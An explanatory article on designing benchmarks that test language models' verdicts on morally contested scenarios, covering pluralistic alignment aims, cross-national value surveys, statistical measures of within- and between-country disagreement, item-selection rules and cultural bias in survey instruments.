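# Benchmarks for AI value judgements on moral scenarios that divide people across cultures

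## Why contested moral questions need a different kind of test

In artificial intelligence research, a benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers put the same questions to many systems and compare the scores. The benchmarks described here test large language models ("models"), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to produce text from large amounts of existing text. Researchers give a model a moral situation and record its verdict. These verdicts have effects outside the laboratory because people already take ethical dilemmas to chatbots and developers increasingly let models act on a user's behalf. But many moral situations divide people, both within and between countries, so the scoring rule is the hardest part to design.

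A researcher can mark every model's arithmetic against an answer key, because 17 times 24 is 408 even if most people get it wrong. Suppose a moral test instead asks whether a man of 24 should refuse a marriage his parents have arranged. He has met the woman once and does not want to marry her, but he knows that refusing will shame his parents before relatives who are already planning the wedding. If the answer key says "yes", a model that sides with the parents scores zero on that question, and the test measures how closely each model agrees with the researcher or the researcher's society.

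*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "correct" answers from "reasonable" ones. An answer is correct if it can be conclusively verified, or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it. The marriage question has several reasonable answers and no correct one, so an answer key can't score it. It is a contested scenario, meaning a described situation on which substantial shares of people give opposing moral verdicts. Each benchmark's designers decide how large a share counts as substantial.

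### Difficulty, division at home, division between countries

A moral scenario can be hard to judge without dividing people. A doctor with one ventilator and two equally sick patients must choose whom to treat, yet most people might agree that either choice is permissible. Two neighbours, by contrast, can each find the morality of abortion obvious and reach opposite conclusions. A questionnaire with two options cannot distinguish these cases, because a 50-50 split may come from people who are unsure and choose almost at random, or from two groups who are sure of opposite answers. To find out which, a researcher has to ask the same people again later or ask how sure they are.

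Polls record division both within and between countries, which makes the two easier to tell apart. *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026), from the US polling organisation Pew Research Center, reports surveys of more than 30,000 adults in 25 countries. Interviewers asked whether each of nine behaviours was morally unacceptable, morally acceptable or not a moral issue. The share of respondents who called homosexuality morally unacceptable was 5% in Germany and in Sweden, 39% in the United States, 93% in Indonesia and 96% in Nigeria. These shares imply that the chance of one randomly chosen person calling homosexuality unacceptable and another not doing so is about 10% for two Swedes, 48% for two Americans, and 91% for a Swede and a Nigerian.

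Sweden and Nigeria disagree, though people within each country nearly agree with one another, and Americans are divided among themselves. Pew Research Center (2026) found that Americans are also split on whether abortion is morally wrong.

Disagreement between countries and disagreement within a country need different kinds of answer key. For homosexuality in Sweden and Nigeria, a researcher could use one key per country and ask a model what people in each place believe. A single national key would not work for the American answers, because Americans disagree with each other. Majorities can also hide division. Evans and colleagues found that at least half of adults in each of 25 countries consider it unacceptable for a married person to have an affair, with a median of 77%, so a table of national majorities would show all 25 countries in agreement. In France, however, the share was 53%, so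 a majority label would leave out the nearly half of the French sample who did not call affairs unacceptable.

Moral views also differ within a country and within a religion. Among Mexicans without a secondary education, 70% called marijuana use wrong, compared with 39% of those with one. In Indonesia, 93% of Muslims considered abortion wrong, but only a third of Muslims in Israel did.

### How earlier tests avoided the problem

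The first large moral benchmarks for language models excluded contested questions. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples on justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday morality. A typical example contrasts pocketing a penny found on the street with taking cash from a wallet found there. English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain supplied the material. Paid online workers relabelled each example, and the team discarded examples with low agreement. The team also avoided asking the workers for scenarios on divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. The longer stories came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. The team kept a story only if it had at least 100 votes and 95% of them agreed.

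Excluding disputed cases made sense for Hendrycks and colleagues, who wanted to know whether models had grasped basic moral concepts at all. In 2020 models had done so only partly, with the best averaging 71% on the ordinary test and 48% on a harder version. Disputed labels would have made those results harder to interpret. But a 95% agreement threshold removes the cases in which societies differ, and even then some difference remained. Annotators in India matched the everyday-morality labels 93.9% of the time. Part of the remaining 6% may be ordinary mistakes, though the researchers took it as a sign of some cultural disagreement about the labels.

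They also set aside about 1,000 stories that had divided the forum's readers, and tested whether a model's uncertainty could distinguish these from the clear cases. On a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation, three models scored 56%, 58% and 69%. A model of that generation could learn the labels on clear cases and still be poor at identifying which cases people argue about.

A year later, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduced Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements of everyday situations to give moral verdicts on request. Its sensitivity to context impressed people at the time. It judged that killing a bear was wrong, killing a bear to save a child was okay, and killing a bear to please a child was wrong. A judgement counted as correct if it matched the crowdworkers' view. By that measure, Delphi was correct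 on 92.8% of examples it had not seen, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, then a leading general model.

In the version published four years later, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) described those crowdworkers as mainly educated, white and American. They acknowledged that Delphi called eating with the left hand in India "normal", although many people there find it unclean and offensive. Delphi could class an action as positive, negative or "discretionary", meaning the decision was up to the individual. For one of their measures, the team merged "discretionary" with "positive" because the boundary between the two was often unclear. This is a fair way to check whether a model can identify wrongdoing, but it discards the only label that might have indicated room for disagreement.

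Delphi's team assessed its free-text verdicts by asking three crowdworkers whether each was plausible and taking the majority answer. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, criticised the use of such a vote as the gold label, as part of a broader argument that average opinion is no substitute for ethics. A vote this small is also unreliable when opinion is divided. If 60% of a population holds one view and 40% the other, a randomly drawn panel of three will side with the minority about 35% of the time. A model that gave the majority view on every such question would therefore be marked wrong on about a third of them. A large enough panel would nearly always side with the majority, but the test would then treat the view held by the other 40% as wrong by definition.

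### What most evaluations still do

Researchers continued to score models against an answer key after both projects. In *Beyond Verdicts*, a 2026 paper at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Between March and July 2025, they searched academic databases, with some help from AI search tools, for work from 2020 onward. They included only papers that tested a model, not those limited to theory or critique. Two people screened the results with help from chatbots, and the team then confirmed each paper by reading it in full. They followed citations backward and forward from the accepted papers for six rounds, until they found nothing new. Of the 69 papers, 34 date from 2024.

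Of the 69 papers, 52 (75%) compared the model's verdicts with some ground truth, usually the judgements of crowdworkers or experts. Sixty-six (96%) used static cases, which are fixed in advance and the same for every model, so newer models may already have been trained on them. Only 10 (15%) tested reasonableness, meaning whether a verdict fell within acceptable moral bounds, whether or not it matched a reference answer. Thirteen (19%) examined whether users can steer a model toward a different moral outlook.

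The 75% figure describes tests of general moral competence, because Snoswell and colleagues left out papers that dealt narrowly with alignment or with moral and cultural identity. Many cross-cultural tests fit that description, so the share is probably lower among tests built around disagreement. A ground truth is also harmless where nearly everyone agrees, as they do on much of ETHICS.

They object to ground truth because, following the philosopher John Rawls, they hold that reasonable people can reasonably disagree on most moral problems above a certain level of complexity. An answer key must then combine many people's judgements, but different methods of combining them give different keys, and there is no reason to prefer one method over another. The combined result may not even be coherent. Suppose the son can accept the marriage, refuse it or ask for a year's delay, and three relatives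 rank these options. One prefers acceptance, then delay, then refusal. Another prefers delay, then refusal, then acceptance. The last prefers refusal, then acceptance, then delay. By two votes to one, acceptance beats delay, delay beats refusal and refusal beats acceptance, so the family as a whole has no consistent ranking even though each relative does.

Snoswell and colleagues would instead test whether the model behaves like a reasonable person. Its verdicts should stay within an acceptable range and come with adequate reasons, it should treat similar cases alike, and its mistakes should be understandable. This is attractive, but someone still has to decide where the acceptable range ends. A designer who sets the boundary from survey answers may build in popular prejudice, while one who relies on moral argument may build in their own views.

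### Three standards for a good answer

Dropping the single answer key leaves open how a model should respond to a contested question. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three aims, and the marriage scenario can illustrate all of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 55% of adults in a country think the son may refuse, 30% think he should marry, and 15% think it depends on how much say his parents gave him.

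Distributional pluralism is the aim that a model's answers vary in the same proportions as a population's. In symbols, for a question x and every possible answer y,

P_M(y | x) = P_G(y | x),

where M is the model and G is the reference population, the people whose answers the researcher compares it with. Put the marriage question to the model 1,000 times in fresh conversations, and about 550 of the replies should favour refusal, 300 marriage and 150 "it depends". This is what a researcher wants from a model that stands in for survey respondents. It is a strange thing to want from an adviser, since the son would get one verdict by lottery. Harmful opinions would also turn up as often as people hold them, as Sorensen and colleagues point out.

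Under Overton pluralism, a single answer sets out all the reasonable views. The name comes from the "Overton window", the political science term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A good reply here would explain that many people think marriage requires the free consent of both partners, that many others think a son should give great weight to his parents' judgement and the family's standing, and that for some the answer depends entirely on how the arrangement came about. The reply would fail if it left out the parents' side, or if it included as reasonable the view that his father may lock him up until he agrees. The danger is false balance, where a marginal opinion gets the same space as a widespread one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has.

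A model has steerable pluralism if it can faithfully take up a stated perspective when asked. If told to reason as someone who puts duty to parents above personal choice, the model should conclude that the son ought to marry and give that person's reasons. If told to put individual consent first, it should conclude that he may refuse. A model that defends refusal both times has failed, however well it argues. A broad instruction, such as to answer as a person from a named country, invites a stereotype, and judging by the Pew figures for the United States, there may be no typical view to reproduce.

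A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. A model that gives the same balanced overview every time meets the Overton standard, but its answers never vary, so they cannot match the 55, 30 and 15% split. A model that matches that split may show each reader only one side.

The choice of standard also leaves open whose answers count. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example of two equal-sized groups in which 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences is wrong about each by 60 percentage points, yet its overall split matches the population's at 50 to 50. They found 29 works in the literature up to October 2026 that named both a pluralistic aim and a real human group to measure against. Ten tested distributional pluralism by country or region, and seven tested steerable pluralism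 that way. None tested Overton pluralism by country, so there is little evidence on whether a model that lays out "the reasonable views" includes those considered reasonable in Lagos or Jakarta.

### The working parts of such a benchmark

A benchmark for contested scenarios has six parts, and a fault in an early one carries through to the end.

1. Survey data. The designers start from a value survey, a questionnaire on moral, social or religious attitudes put to samples in many countries, such as the World Values Survey.
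2. Measured disagreement. From the answers they work out which questions divide people, by how much, and whether the division lies within countries or between them.
3. Scenario. They turn an abstract question into a concrete situation. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, for instance, start from a question about how important religion is in the respondent's life. They turn it into a choice about a company that may replace religious holidays with elective ones. The original question is then the anchor item, and its human answers serve as the reference for the scenario.
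4. The model's answer. The researchers obtain a verdict, which may change with the wording, the order of the options or the country named in the instructions.
5. Score. They compare the model's answers with the human ones under one of the three standards.
6. Interpretation. Somebody has to decide what the number supports. A close match on the holiday scenario may show that a model reproduces a population's attitude to religion, or only its attitude to days off.

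## Survey data on values and how disagreement is computed from them

Surveying a thousand or more people in each of several dozen countries is slow and expensive, so benchmark designers usually use answers that social scientists have already collected. Much of this data comes from the World Values Survey, the European Values Study, the Pew Research Center's international polls and the European Social Survey. Respondents give moral verdicts on some questions and say what they find important in life on others, and designers can't use the two kinds of answer in the same way.

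### The survey programmes

The World Values Survey is a network of national research teams that survey adults in their own countries with a shared questionnaire, in rounds called waves. The first wave dates to 1981 and the fifth to 2005–2008, according to the catalogue of the IHSN, an international network for household surveys. The seventh began in 2017. The eighth started in January 2024, and its organisers planned to finish it in 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey*.

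Interviewers normally visit people at home and record their answers on paper or on a computer, according to the national team WVS Indonesia, but practice varies. For the eighth wave in South Africa, interviewers questioned 4,000 adults in seven languages, according to Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *Tracking the Pulse of the People*. For the seventh wave in New Zealand, the World Values Survey team posted questionnaires to people on the electoral roll. In South Korea, Gallup Korea left out the island of Jeju, where less than 1% of Koreans live, and aimed for 1,200 adults, according to the World Values Survey's notes.

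Survey teams also differ in how they choose people. Some draw a full probability sample, in which every adult has a known chance of selection, and are not allowed to replace anyone who refuses. Others fill quotas, such as a set number of young women in each region. The usual margin of error assumes random selection, so strictly it applies only to probability samples.

For moral benchmarks, the most useful part of the questionnaire is a list of actions that respondents rate from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10 ("always justifiable"). The seventh wave has 19 of these items, including divorce, abortion, homosexuality, euthanasia, sex before marriage, political violence and cheating on taxes. They are natural anchor items because respondents give a verdict on each action. But the items don't describe specific cases, so a respondent who gives abortion a 5 may be torn about all abortions, or may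 firmly approve of some and firmly reject others.

Careless handling of missing answers can distort the results. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) compared models with national averages on all 19 items, but recoded "don't know" and "no answer" as 0 before averaging. The scale starts at 1, "never justifiable", so every non-answer counted as stricter than the strictest possible answer. If 90% of a sample average 6 and the other 10% decline to answer, the national score falls to 5.4. A country where people are reluctant to discuss homosexuality would then look more hostile to it than the actual answers indicate. Dropping the non-answers is better, though it assumes that people who didn't answer have similar views to those who did.

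The European Values Study covers many of the same topics in Europe, and researchers merge the two datasets into the Integrated Values Surveys. Under the European Values Study's *Cooperation agreement* (2023), the European organisation takes primary responsibility for Europe and the World Values Survey for everywhere else. Their joint file for 2024–2028 will hold only the common core of questions that appear in both questionnaires, plus background facts about the respondents. A designer who picks a question outside the core may therefore have few European answers, or none. Some European countries may avoid this by giving each questionnaire to half of a larger sample, with at least 1,200 people in each half. European interviews run from 2026 to 2028, while the earliest ones elsewhere took place in 2024, so a gap between two countries may partly reflect a change of opinion over time.

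Pew's newest round of moral questions, reported by Evans and colleagues, covers 25 countries. AI researchers still use the 2013 round, which covered eight behaviours in 39 countries. Mohammadi and colleagues used it in 2025, so they compared recent models with 12-year-old opinions.

Mohammadi and colleagues scored Pew survey answers as +1 for "acceptable", −1 for "unacceptable", and 0 for everything else, including "not a moral issue", "depends on the situation" and refusals. A country split evenly between approval and condemnation therefore averages 0, the same as a country with no disagreement because everyone thinks the behaviour is not a moral issue.

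The European Social Survey uses a 21-item questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic human values. Strack and Dobewall analysed its answers from 98 samples in 33 countries, collected between 2002 and 2008. Each item is a short portrait of a person, and respondents rate how much they resemble that person on a six-point scale. *AI Psychometrics* quotes one from a longer version of the questionnaire: "Thinking up new ideas and being creative is important to her". The portraits make poor anchor items because they record priorities, and two people who both care about tradition may still disagree about euthanasia. They are more useful for identifying which values conflict in a scenario, such as conformity and independence in the arranged marriage scenario.

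### How ten questions become a cultural map

The best-known summary of these surveys is the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which plots each country on two axes, one running from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression values. In *Changing Mass Priorities*, Inglehart and Welzel (2010) connect the first axis with the shift from farming to industry, which tends to weaken religious authority, and the second with the prosperity that follows industrialisation. They argue that people who grow up taking survival for granted give more weight to free choice, tolerance and taking part in public life.

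Ten survey measures are enough to reproduce both axes. The University of Denver's *World Value Survey Data* gives the wording of each measure and how strongly it correlates with its axis, based on national results from 65 societies surveyed in the 1990s.

| Traditional end of the first axis | Correlation | Survival end of the second axis | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| God is very important | 0.91 | Security comes before self-expression | 0.86 |
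| Children should learn obedience and faith more than independence and determination | 0.88 | Respondent is not very happy | 0.81 |
| Abortion is never justifiable | 0.78 | Homosexuality is never justifiable | 0.78 |
| Strong national pride | 0.78 | Has not signed a petition and would not | 0.77 |
| More respect for authority would be good | 0.72 | People should be very careful about trusting others | 0.56 |

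Two of the ten are small indices. For the one on children, respondents choose up to five qualities from a list. Researchers code a chosen quality as 1 and an unchosen one as 2, then calculate

autonomy = (faith + obedience) − (independence + determination).

A parent who picks independence and determination but neither of the others scores (2 + 2) − (1 + 1) = 2. A parent who makes the opposite choices scores −2. For the security index, respondents pick their first and second priorities from four national goals. Picking order and fighting rising prices scores 1, picking free speech and more say in government scores 3, and picking one goal from each pair scores 2.

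Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, rebuilt a map of this kind from the 88 countries with complete data on all ten measures. They first averaged the answers within each country. They then standardised the averages, which means subtracting the mean across countries and dividing by the standard deviation, so that a ten-point question doesn't outweigh a two-point one. Next they applied principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of the ten measures that varies most between countries (PC1), and then the weighted sum that captures most of the remaining variation while being uncorrelated with the first (PC2). Finally they stretched and shifted the results to match the published map:

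x = 1.81 · PC1 + 0.38
y = 1.61 · PC2 − 0.01

The University of Denver's version also uses a varimax rotation, which turns the two axes together until each measure counts heavily towards one and lightly towards the other. This makes the axes easier to name.

Countries' relative positions on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map are stable over time. Inglehart and Welzel report that countries' scores in successive survey waves correlate at 0.95 on the survival axis and 0.92 on the traditional axis. The two axes account for more than 70% of the cross-national variance in the ten measures they are based on, according to KTH, the technical university in Stockholm. The 2023 edition of the map covers 111 countries and societies, according to idw, a German science news service.

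That 70% refers to differences between national averages, which leave out disagreement inside each country. If half of one country rates homosexuality 1 and the other half rates it 10, the average is 5.5. The average is also 5.5 in a country where half the people answer 5 and half answer 6. Both countries get the same score on this item, though opinion is sharply divided only in the first. The map is also a weak guide to moral verdicts, because only two of its ten measures are based on them. A country's position on the map could change because its people became happier or signed more petitions.

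The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) announcement describes the general drift towards secular and self-expression values as "emancipatory moral progression", which is a moral judgement about the data. A benchmark designer who treated the upper right of the map, where these values are strongest, as better would be deciding which moral answers are correct.

### Four measures of disagreement

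To keep the information that an average throws away, a designer can work with the whole answer distribution. Let p_k be the share of people who choose option k. Entropy measures how evenly they spread across the options:

H(p) = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

Entropy is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and highest when every option is equally popular. The maximum is 1 bit for two options and about 3.3 bits for a ten-point scale. Researchers can calculate entropy for one country or for all the countries pooled, but the pooled figure doesn't show who disagrees with whom.

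The between-country share of variance separates the two sources. Give each country c a weight w_c, with the weights adding up to 1. Let μ_c be its average answer, σ_c² the variance of answers inside it, and μ the overall average. Then

total variance = Σ w_c σ_c² + Σ w_c (μ_c − μ)².

The first sum measures disagreement within countries, and the second measures disagreement between them. The between-country share is the second sum divided by the total. It ranges from 0, when every country has the same average, to 1, when people within each country all give the same answer but the countries differ.

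Jensen–Shannon divergence makes a similar comparison with entropy in place of variance. If P_c is the answer distribution in country c,

JSD = H(Σ w_c P_c) − Σ w_c H(P_c).

This is the entropy of the pooled answers minus the average entropy within countries. It equals the information, in bits, that a person's country gives about their answer.

The cultural fixation index comes from population genetics, where biologists use the same formula to measure how far groups differ in their gene variants. Survey questions take the place of genes, and answers take the place of variants. Let D = 1 − Σ p_k², the chance that two randomly chosen people give different answers. With D_T for two people from the pooled population and D_S for two people from the same country, averaged over countries,

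F = (D_T − D_S) / D_T.

Researchers usually apply it to a pair of countries and average over many questions, which produces a single cultural distance between the two.

To illustrate the measures, suppose four countries of equal size answer three yes-or-no questions about whether an action is acceptable. On item A, every country splits 50/50. On item B, approval in the four countries is 10%, 30%, 70% and 90%. On item C, approval is 90% in every country.

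| | Item A | Item B | Item C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in the four countries | 50, 50, 50, 50% | 10, 30, 70, 90% | 90, 90, 90, 90% |
| Pooled approval | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Entropy of the pooled answers | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Average entropy inside a country | 1 bit | 0.68 bits | 0.47 bits |
| Between-country share of variance | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0 | 0.32 bits | 0 |

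Pooling makes A and B look identical. If approval is scored as 1 and disapproval as 0, the total variance for B is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The national averages lie 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 from the overall average, so the between-country variance is (0.16 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.16) / 4 = 0.10, and its share of the total is 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.40. The fixation index is always equal to this share when there are two options. In B, two people drawn at random from the pool disagree half the time, and two people from the same country disagree 30% of the time on average, so F = (0.5 − 0.3) / 0.5 = 0.40.

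Items A and C both have a between-country share of 0, although respondents in every country split evenly on A and almost everyone agrees on C. A benchmark designer therefore needs to measure overall disagreement as well as how it divides between and within countries.

On a ten-point scale, the between-country share and the divergence can be the same whether two countries' answers are close together or far apart. If everyone in one country answers 1 and everyone in the other answers 2, the share is 1 and the divergence is 1 bit. Both values stay the same if everyone in the second country answers 10 instead, but the between-country variance rises from 0.25 to 20.25.

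The designer also has to decide how to weight the countries. Counting every country equally gives an Icelander far more influence than an Indian, while counting every person equally lets a few large countries dominate the pooled result. If the country with 90% approval on item B had ten times the population of each of the others, counting people equally would raise pooled approval from 50% to 78% but lower the between-country share only slightly, from 0.40 to 0.37.

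### How much of the disagreement lies between countries

Researchers have given answers that sound contradictory about whether values differ more between countries or within them. Inglehart and Welzel write that differences between countries "dwarf" those within them. The share of people who say God is very important to them ranges from 3% in the most secular countries to 98% in the most traditional. Most nationalities are at least one or two standard deviations from the Italians on the cultural map, and nationality predicts a person's position much better than education, income or sex does.

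Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared data from students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries, and the World Values Survey in 62 countries, about 169,000 people in all. They found more consensus than disagreement about which values matter, and rejected strong claims that culture determines values. People everywhere gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, relatedness and competence. Only conformity values showed a pattern suited to measuring culture as a shared system of meaning. Fischer and Schwartz also ruled out two statistical explanations for their results: that people rate themselves against their compatriots, and that nations differ in how they use rating scales.

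The findings conflict partly because the studies asked different questions. Inglehart and Welzel chose measures that capture the main differences between countries, several of which concern religion or sex. Fischer and Schwartz asked about general priorities, such as freedom and close relationships, which almost everyone values to some degree. For personal values of this kind, differences between countries usually account for an estimated 5% to 20% of the variation.

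If two equally large countries have averages that differ by d within-country standard deviations, the share of the total variance that lies between them is (d²/4) / (1 + d²/4). A gap of one standard deviation gives 20%, and a gap of two gives 50%. Two countries can therefore be far apart on a cultural map while half or more of the variance is within countries. Nationality can also predict an individual's answer better than education does when neither predicts it very well.

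Single moral questions can divide countries far more than general values do. In Pew's data, 5% of respondents in Germany, 5% in Sweden, 39% in the United States, 93% in Indonesia and 96% in Nigeria call homosexuality "unacceptable". If the five countries are weighted equally, differences between countries account for 0.65 of the variance in these answers. Without Indonesia and Nigeria, that share drops to 0.19. The result depends on which countries are included, and a list dominated by rich democracies will make moral disagreement look as if it lies mostly within countries.

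### Topics that divide countries most

Religion and sexuality produce the largest gaps between countries in the World Values Survey, while questions about science, or about the qualities children should learn, produce smaller ones. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports that 90 societies widely agreed on whether a behaviour in a given situation is vulgar, inconsiderate or senseless, but differed in how much moral weight they gave each concern. Societies with a more individualistic morality were more tolerant of vulgarity and stricter about inconsiderate behaviour. A good scenario might therefore set two of these concerns against each other, since people who describe the act in the same way can still judge it differently.

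*Exploring cultural and individual differences in the hierarchy of moral concern* examined the "moral circle", the range of beings whose welfare a person feels obliged to consider, using data from 6,665 participants in 41 cultural groups. Earlier work, all from a few English-speaking countries, had found a typical order: family and friends first, then members of one's own group such as a co-worker, then outsiders such as a foreign citizen, then the environment, and criminals last. The researchers broke this order into 13 rankings, 11 of which held on average across the groups. Countries culturally closer to the original American sample had more similar hierarchies.

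In *Does a forest matter more than a foreigner?* (Dolan, 2026), university students in 41 groups sorted 30 entities into four rings of moral standing. Disagreement between the groups was concentrated on animals and the environment. Only 21 groups placed people such as foreign citizens and political opponents above coral reefs and old-growth forests. Individuals also differed most on these topics, which therefore divide people within countries as well as between them.

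Students are an unusual sample, and they may resemble one another across countries more than their parents do. *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness*, by Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, instead uses national samples from the World Values Survey and the European Social Survey, covering about 640,000 people. In every data set, at least a quarter of participants valued nature more than humans. A scenario about whether to spend public money on a threatened forest or on refugees would therefore be a promising candidate for a benchmark of contested judgements, unlike one about whether to rescue a sister or a murderer.

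### A selection rule that allows for sampling error

Survey shares are estimates, so an item can look contested by chance when a designer is deciding which items to keep. With 1,200 independent interviews, a share of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 2.8 percentage points, and a gap between two such countries has a margin of about 4 points. The European Values Study's *Methodology EVS 2017* sets an effective sample size of 1,200 for countries with more than 2 million people and 1,000 for smaller ones. The effective size can be smaller than the number of interviews. Interviewers often question several people in the same village, and neighbours tend to think alike, so 1,200 interviews may give only as much information as 800 independent ones.

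A designer could define a "substantial share" as at least 25%, and count an item as dividing countries if at least a tenth of the variance lies between them. Both thresholds are choices, so the designer should publish them before looking at any model's results.

1. Drop the non-answers and decide which answers count as opposing verdicts. On a ten-point scale, a cut between 5 and 6 turns people who may both mean "it depends" into opponents. Setting 1–3 against 8–10 is stricter and leaves the middle out of both camps.
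2. In each country, take the smaller camp's share m and the effective sample size n. The item divides that country if m − 1.96 × √(m(1 − m)/n) is at least 0.25.
3. Pool the countries with equal weights and calculate the between-country share. Estimate its uncertainty by drawing new samples, with replacement, from each country's respondents a few thousand times and recalculating. The item divides countries if 97.5% of the results exceed 0.10 and the smaller camp in the pool also clears the 25% test.
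4. Keep any item that passes step 2 in several countries or passes step 3, and record which test it passed.

Step 3 includes the 25% condition because the between-country share is a ratio and can be fairly high even when a large majority in every country disapproves. For example, if approval is 1% in three countries and 25% in a fourth, the share is about 0.17.

With 1,200 effective interviews per country, item A qualifies as a question that divides people within a country, but item C does not. Item B qualifies as a question that divides countries, with a between-country share of roughly 0.38 to 0.42. On item B, the two middle countries, with 30% and 70% approval, are also divided internally.

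Real survey results can fall very close to the threshold for counting a country as divided. In Poland, 28% call homosexuality morally unacceptable, one of the highest shares among the European countries in Pew's new round, according to Evangelical Focus' *Sweden, UK and Netherlands regard themselves as ‘more moral’*. With 1,200 independent interviews, the lower limit would be 25.5% and Poland would count as divided. If clustering cut the effective number to 800, the lower limit would be 24.9% and Poland would not count. Contraception is further from the threshold among European Christians, since fewer than 14% of them call it morally unacceptable in any of the European countries surveyed, according to The Tablet's *Moral attitudes vary starkly between Christians across the world, survey reveals* (2026).

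Running the test many times can also produce false positives. The World Values Survey's 19 items in 55 countries make 1,045 tests. If every true share lay exactly on the threshold, about 26 would pass by chance, which is why step 4 requires division in several countries. None of this corrects for a question that people in different countries understand differently, since a larger sample makes the estimates more precise but doesn't remove the difference in understanding.

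### Choosing items on which models disagree

Some researchers select dilemmas without survey data, keeping those on which several models give different answers. For *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) generated 750 ethical dilemmas by varying the type of conflict, the relationships, the setting and the source of ambiguity. They then had three language models assess the dilemmas and kept only those with a Jensen–Shannon divergence above 0.2 between the models' answers. The finished task contains 196 dilemmas. This filter suits their purpose, because they were testing whether a model can predict its own later choice and needed dilemmas whose outcome was hard to guess.

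This filter would not suit a benchmark about human disagreement, because it applies the formula used to compare countries to the distributions of models instead. If three judge models give an option probabilities of 90%, 50% and 10%, the divergence is 0.35 bits and the filter keeps the dilemma. At 80%, 50% and 20%, the divergence is 0.19 bits and the filter drops it. If all three give the option a probability of 95%, the divergence is 0, and the filter drops the dilemma even if the public is evenly split.

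The last case, where models agree but people don't, does the most damage. Developers train many models on similar text and adjust them with similar methods, so the models may all give the same answer even when half of humanity rejects it. A filter based on model disagreement would remove the items that could reveal this. It could also let in items that people agree on, because models sometimes differ over a clumsy sentence that any human reader would understand. The selection would also change with each new set of model judges, even though the human disagreement had not changed.

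Once researchers have used human answers to identify the contested items, model disagreement shows which of those items can help rank the models. An item on which every model gives the same verdict cannot, but it may still belong in the benchmark because it could show that all the models side with the same half of the public.

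## Cultural bias in the survey instruments

Survey answers may differ between two countries because of how translators worded the question, how people in each country use a rating scale, or whom the interviewers reached, even if opinions are the same. These factors can also hide real disagreement. A benchmark that uses the survey as its reference carries any such error into its model scores.

### How a questionnaire distorts the answers

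Translation is the most obvious cause of cultural bias in surveys. If one version of a questionnaire asks whether "euthanasia" is justifiable and another asks about "helping a dying patient to go in peace", the second will draw more approval from people with the same views. Survey teams often guard against this with back-translation, in which a second translator translates the local version back into the original language and the team compares the result with the original. This catches plain mistakes but can miss a difference in tone, because a sensible translator would turn both phrases back into "euthanasia".

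An accurate translation can still mean different things to different people. In the sixth wave of the World Values Survey, respondents rated how essential it is to democracy that "people obey their rulers". Researchers had treated a high rating as a sign of authoritarian ideas. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* found that high ratings were also associated with support for free elections and civil rights. Some respondents may have been thinking of citizens who obey the laws of an elected government.

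*How a misunderstanding knocked 30 years of collectivism research off course* (Talhelm, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points to evidence that people in some cultures agree with more survey statements, even contradictory ones. If 60% of a sample agree that a son should marry the woman his parents choose, and 60% agree that he should choose for himself, at least 20% have agreed with both. A survey that included only one of these statements would find a majority in favour of whichever one it included.

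Another response style is to avoid the ends of the scale. Suppose two countries are each evenly split on abortion. In one, half the people answer 2 out of 10 and half answer 9. In the other, people with equally firm views answer 4 and 7. Both countries average 5.5, but the variance is 12.25 in the first and 2.25 in the second. A designer who compares answers of 1–3 with answers of 8–10 would find the first country completely divided and nobody in either group in the second. Dividing the scale between 5 and 6 would show a 50-50 split in both.

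Respondents may rate themselves relative to other people in their own country. An American rating her sense of family duty may compare herself with other Americans, while a Chinese respondent compares himself with other Chinese people. If everybody did this, every country would average near the middle of the scale, and real differences between countries would disappear from the results. Questions that ask respondents to describe themselves are the most vulnerable to this problem, although Fischer and Schwartz ruled it out as an explanation for their findings on value priorities. People have less reason to compare themselves with others when they are asked whether abortion is justifiable.

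Some people hide views that might shock the interviewer, which survey researchers call social desirability bias. If 20% of a country's people accept homosexuality but half of those who do deny it to the interviewer, the survey records 10%. The chance that two randomly chosen people give different answers then falls from 32% to 18%, and the country looks more united than it is. A postal questionnaire, like the one New Zealanders received, offers more privacy than an interview at home, so part of a gap between New Zealand and another country may come from the survey method.

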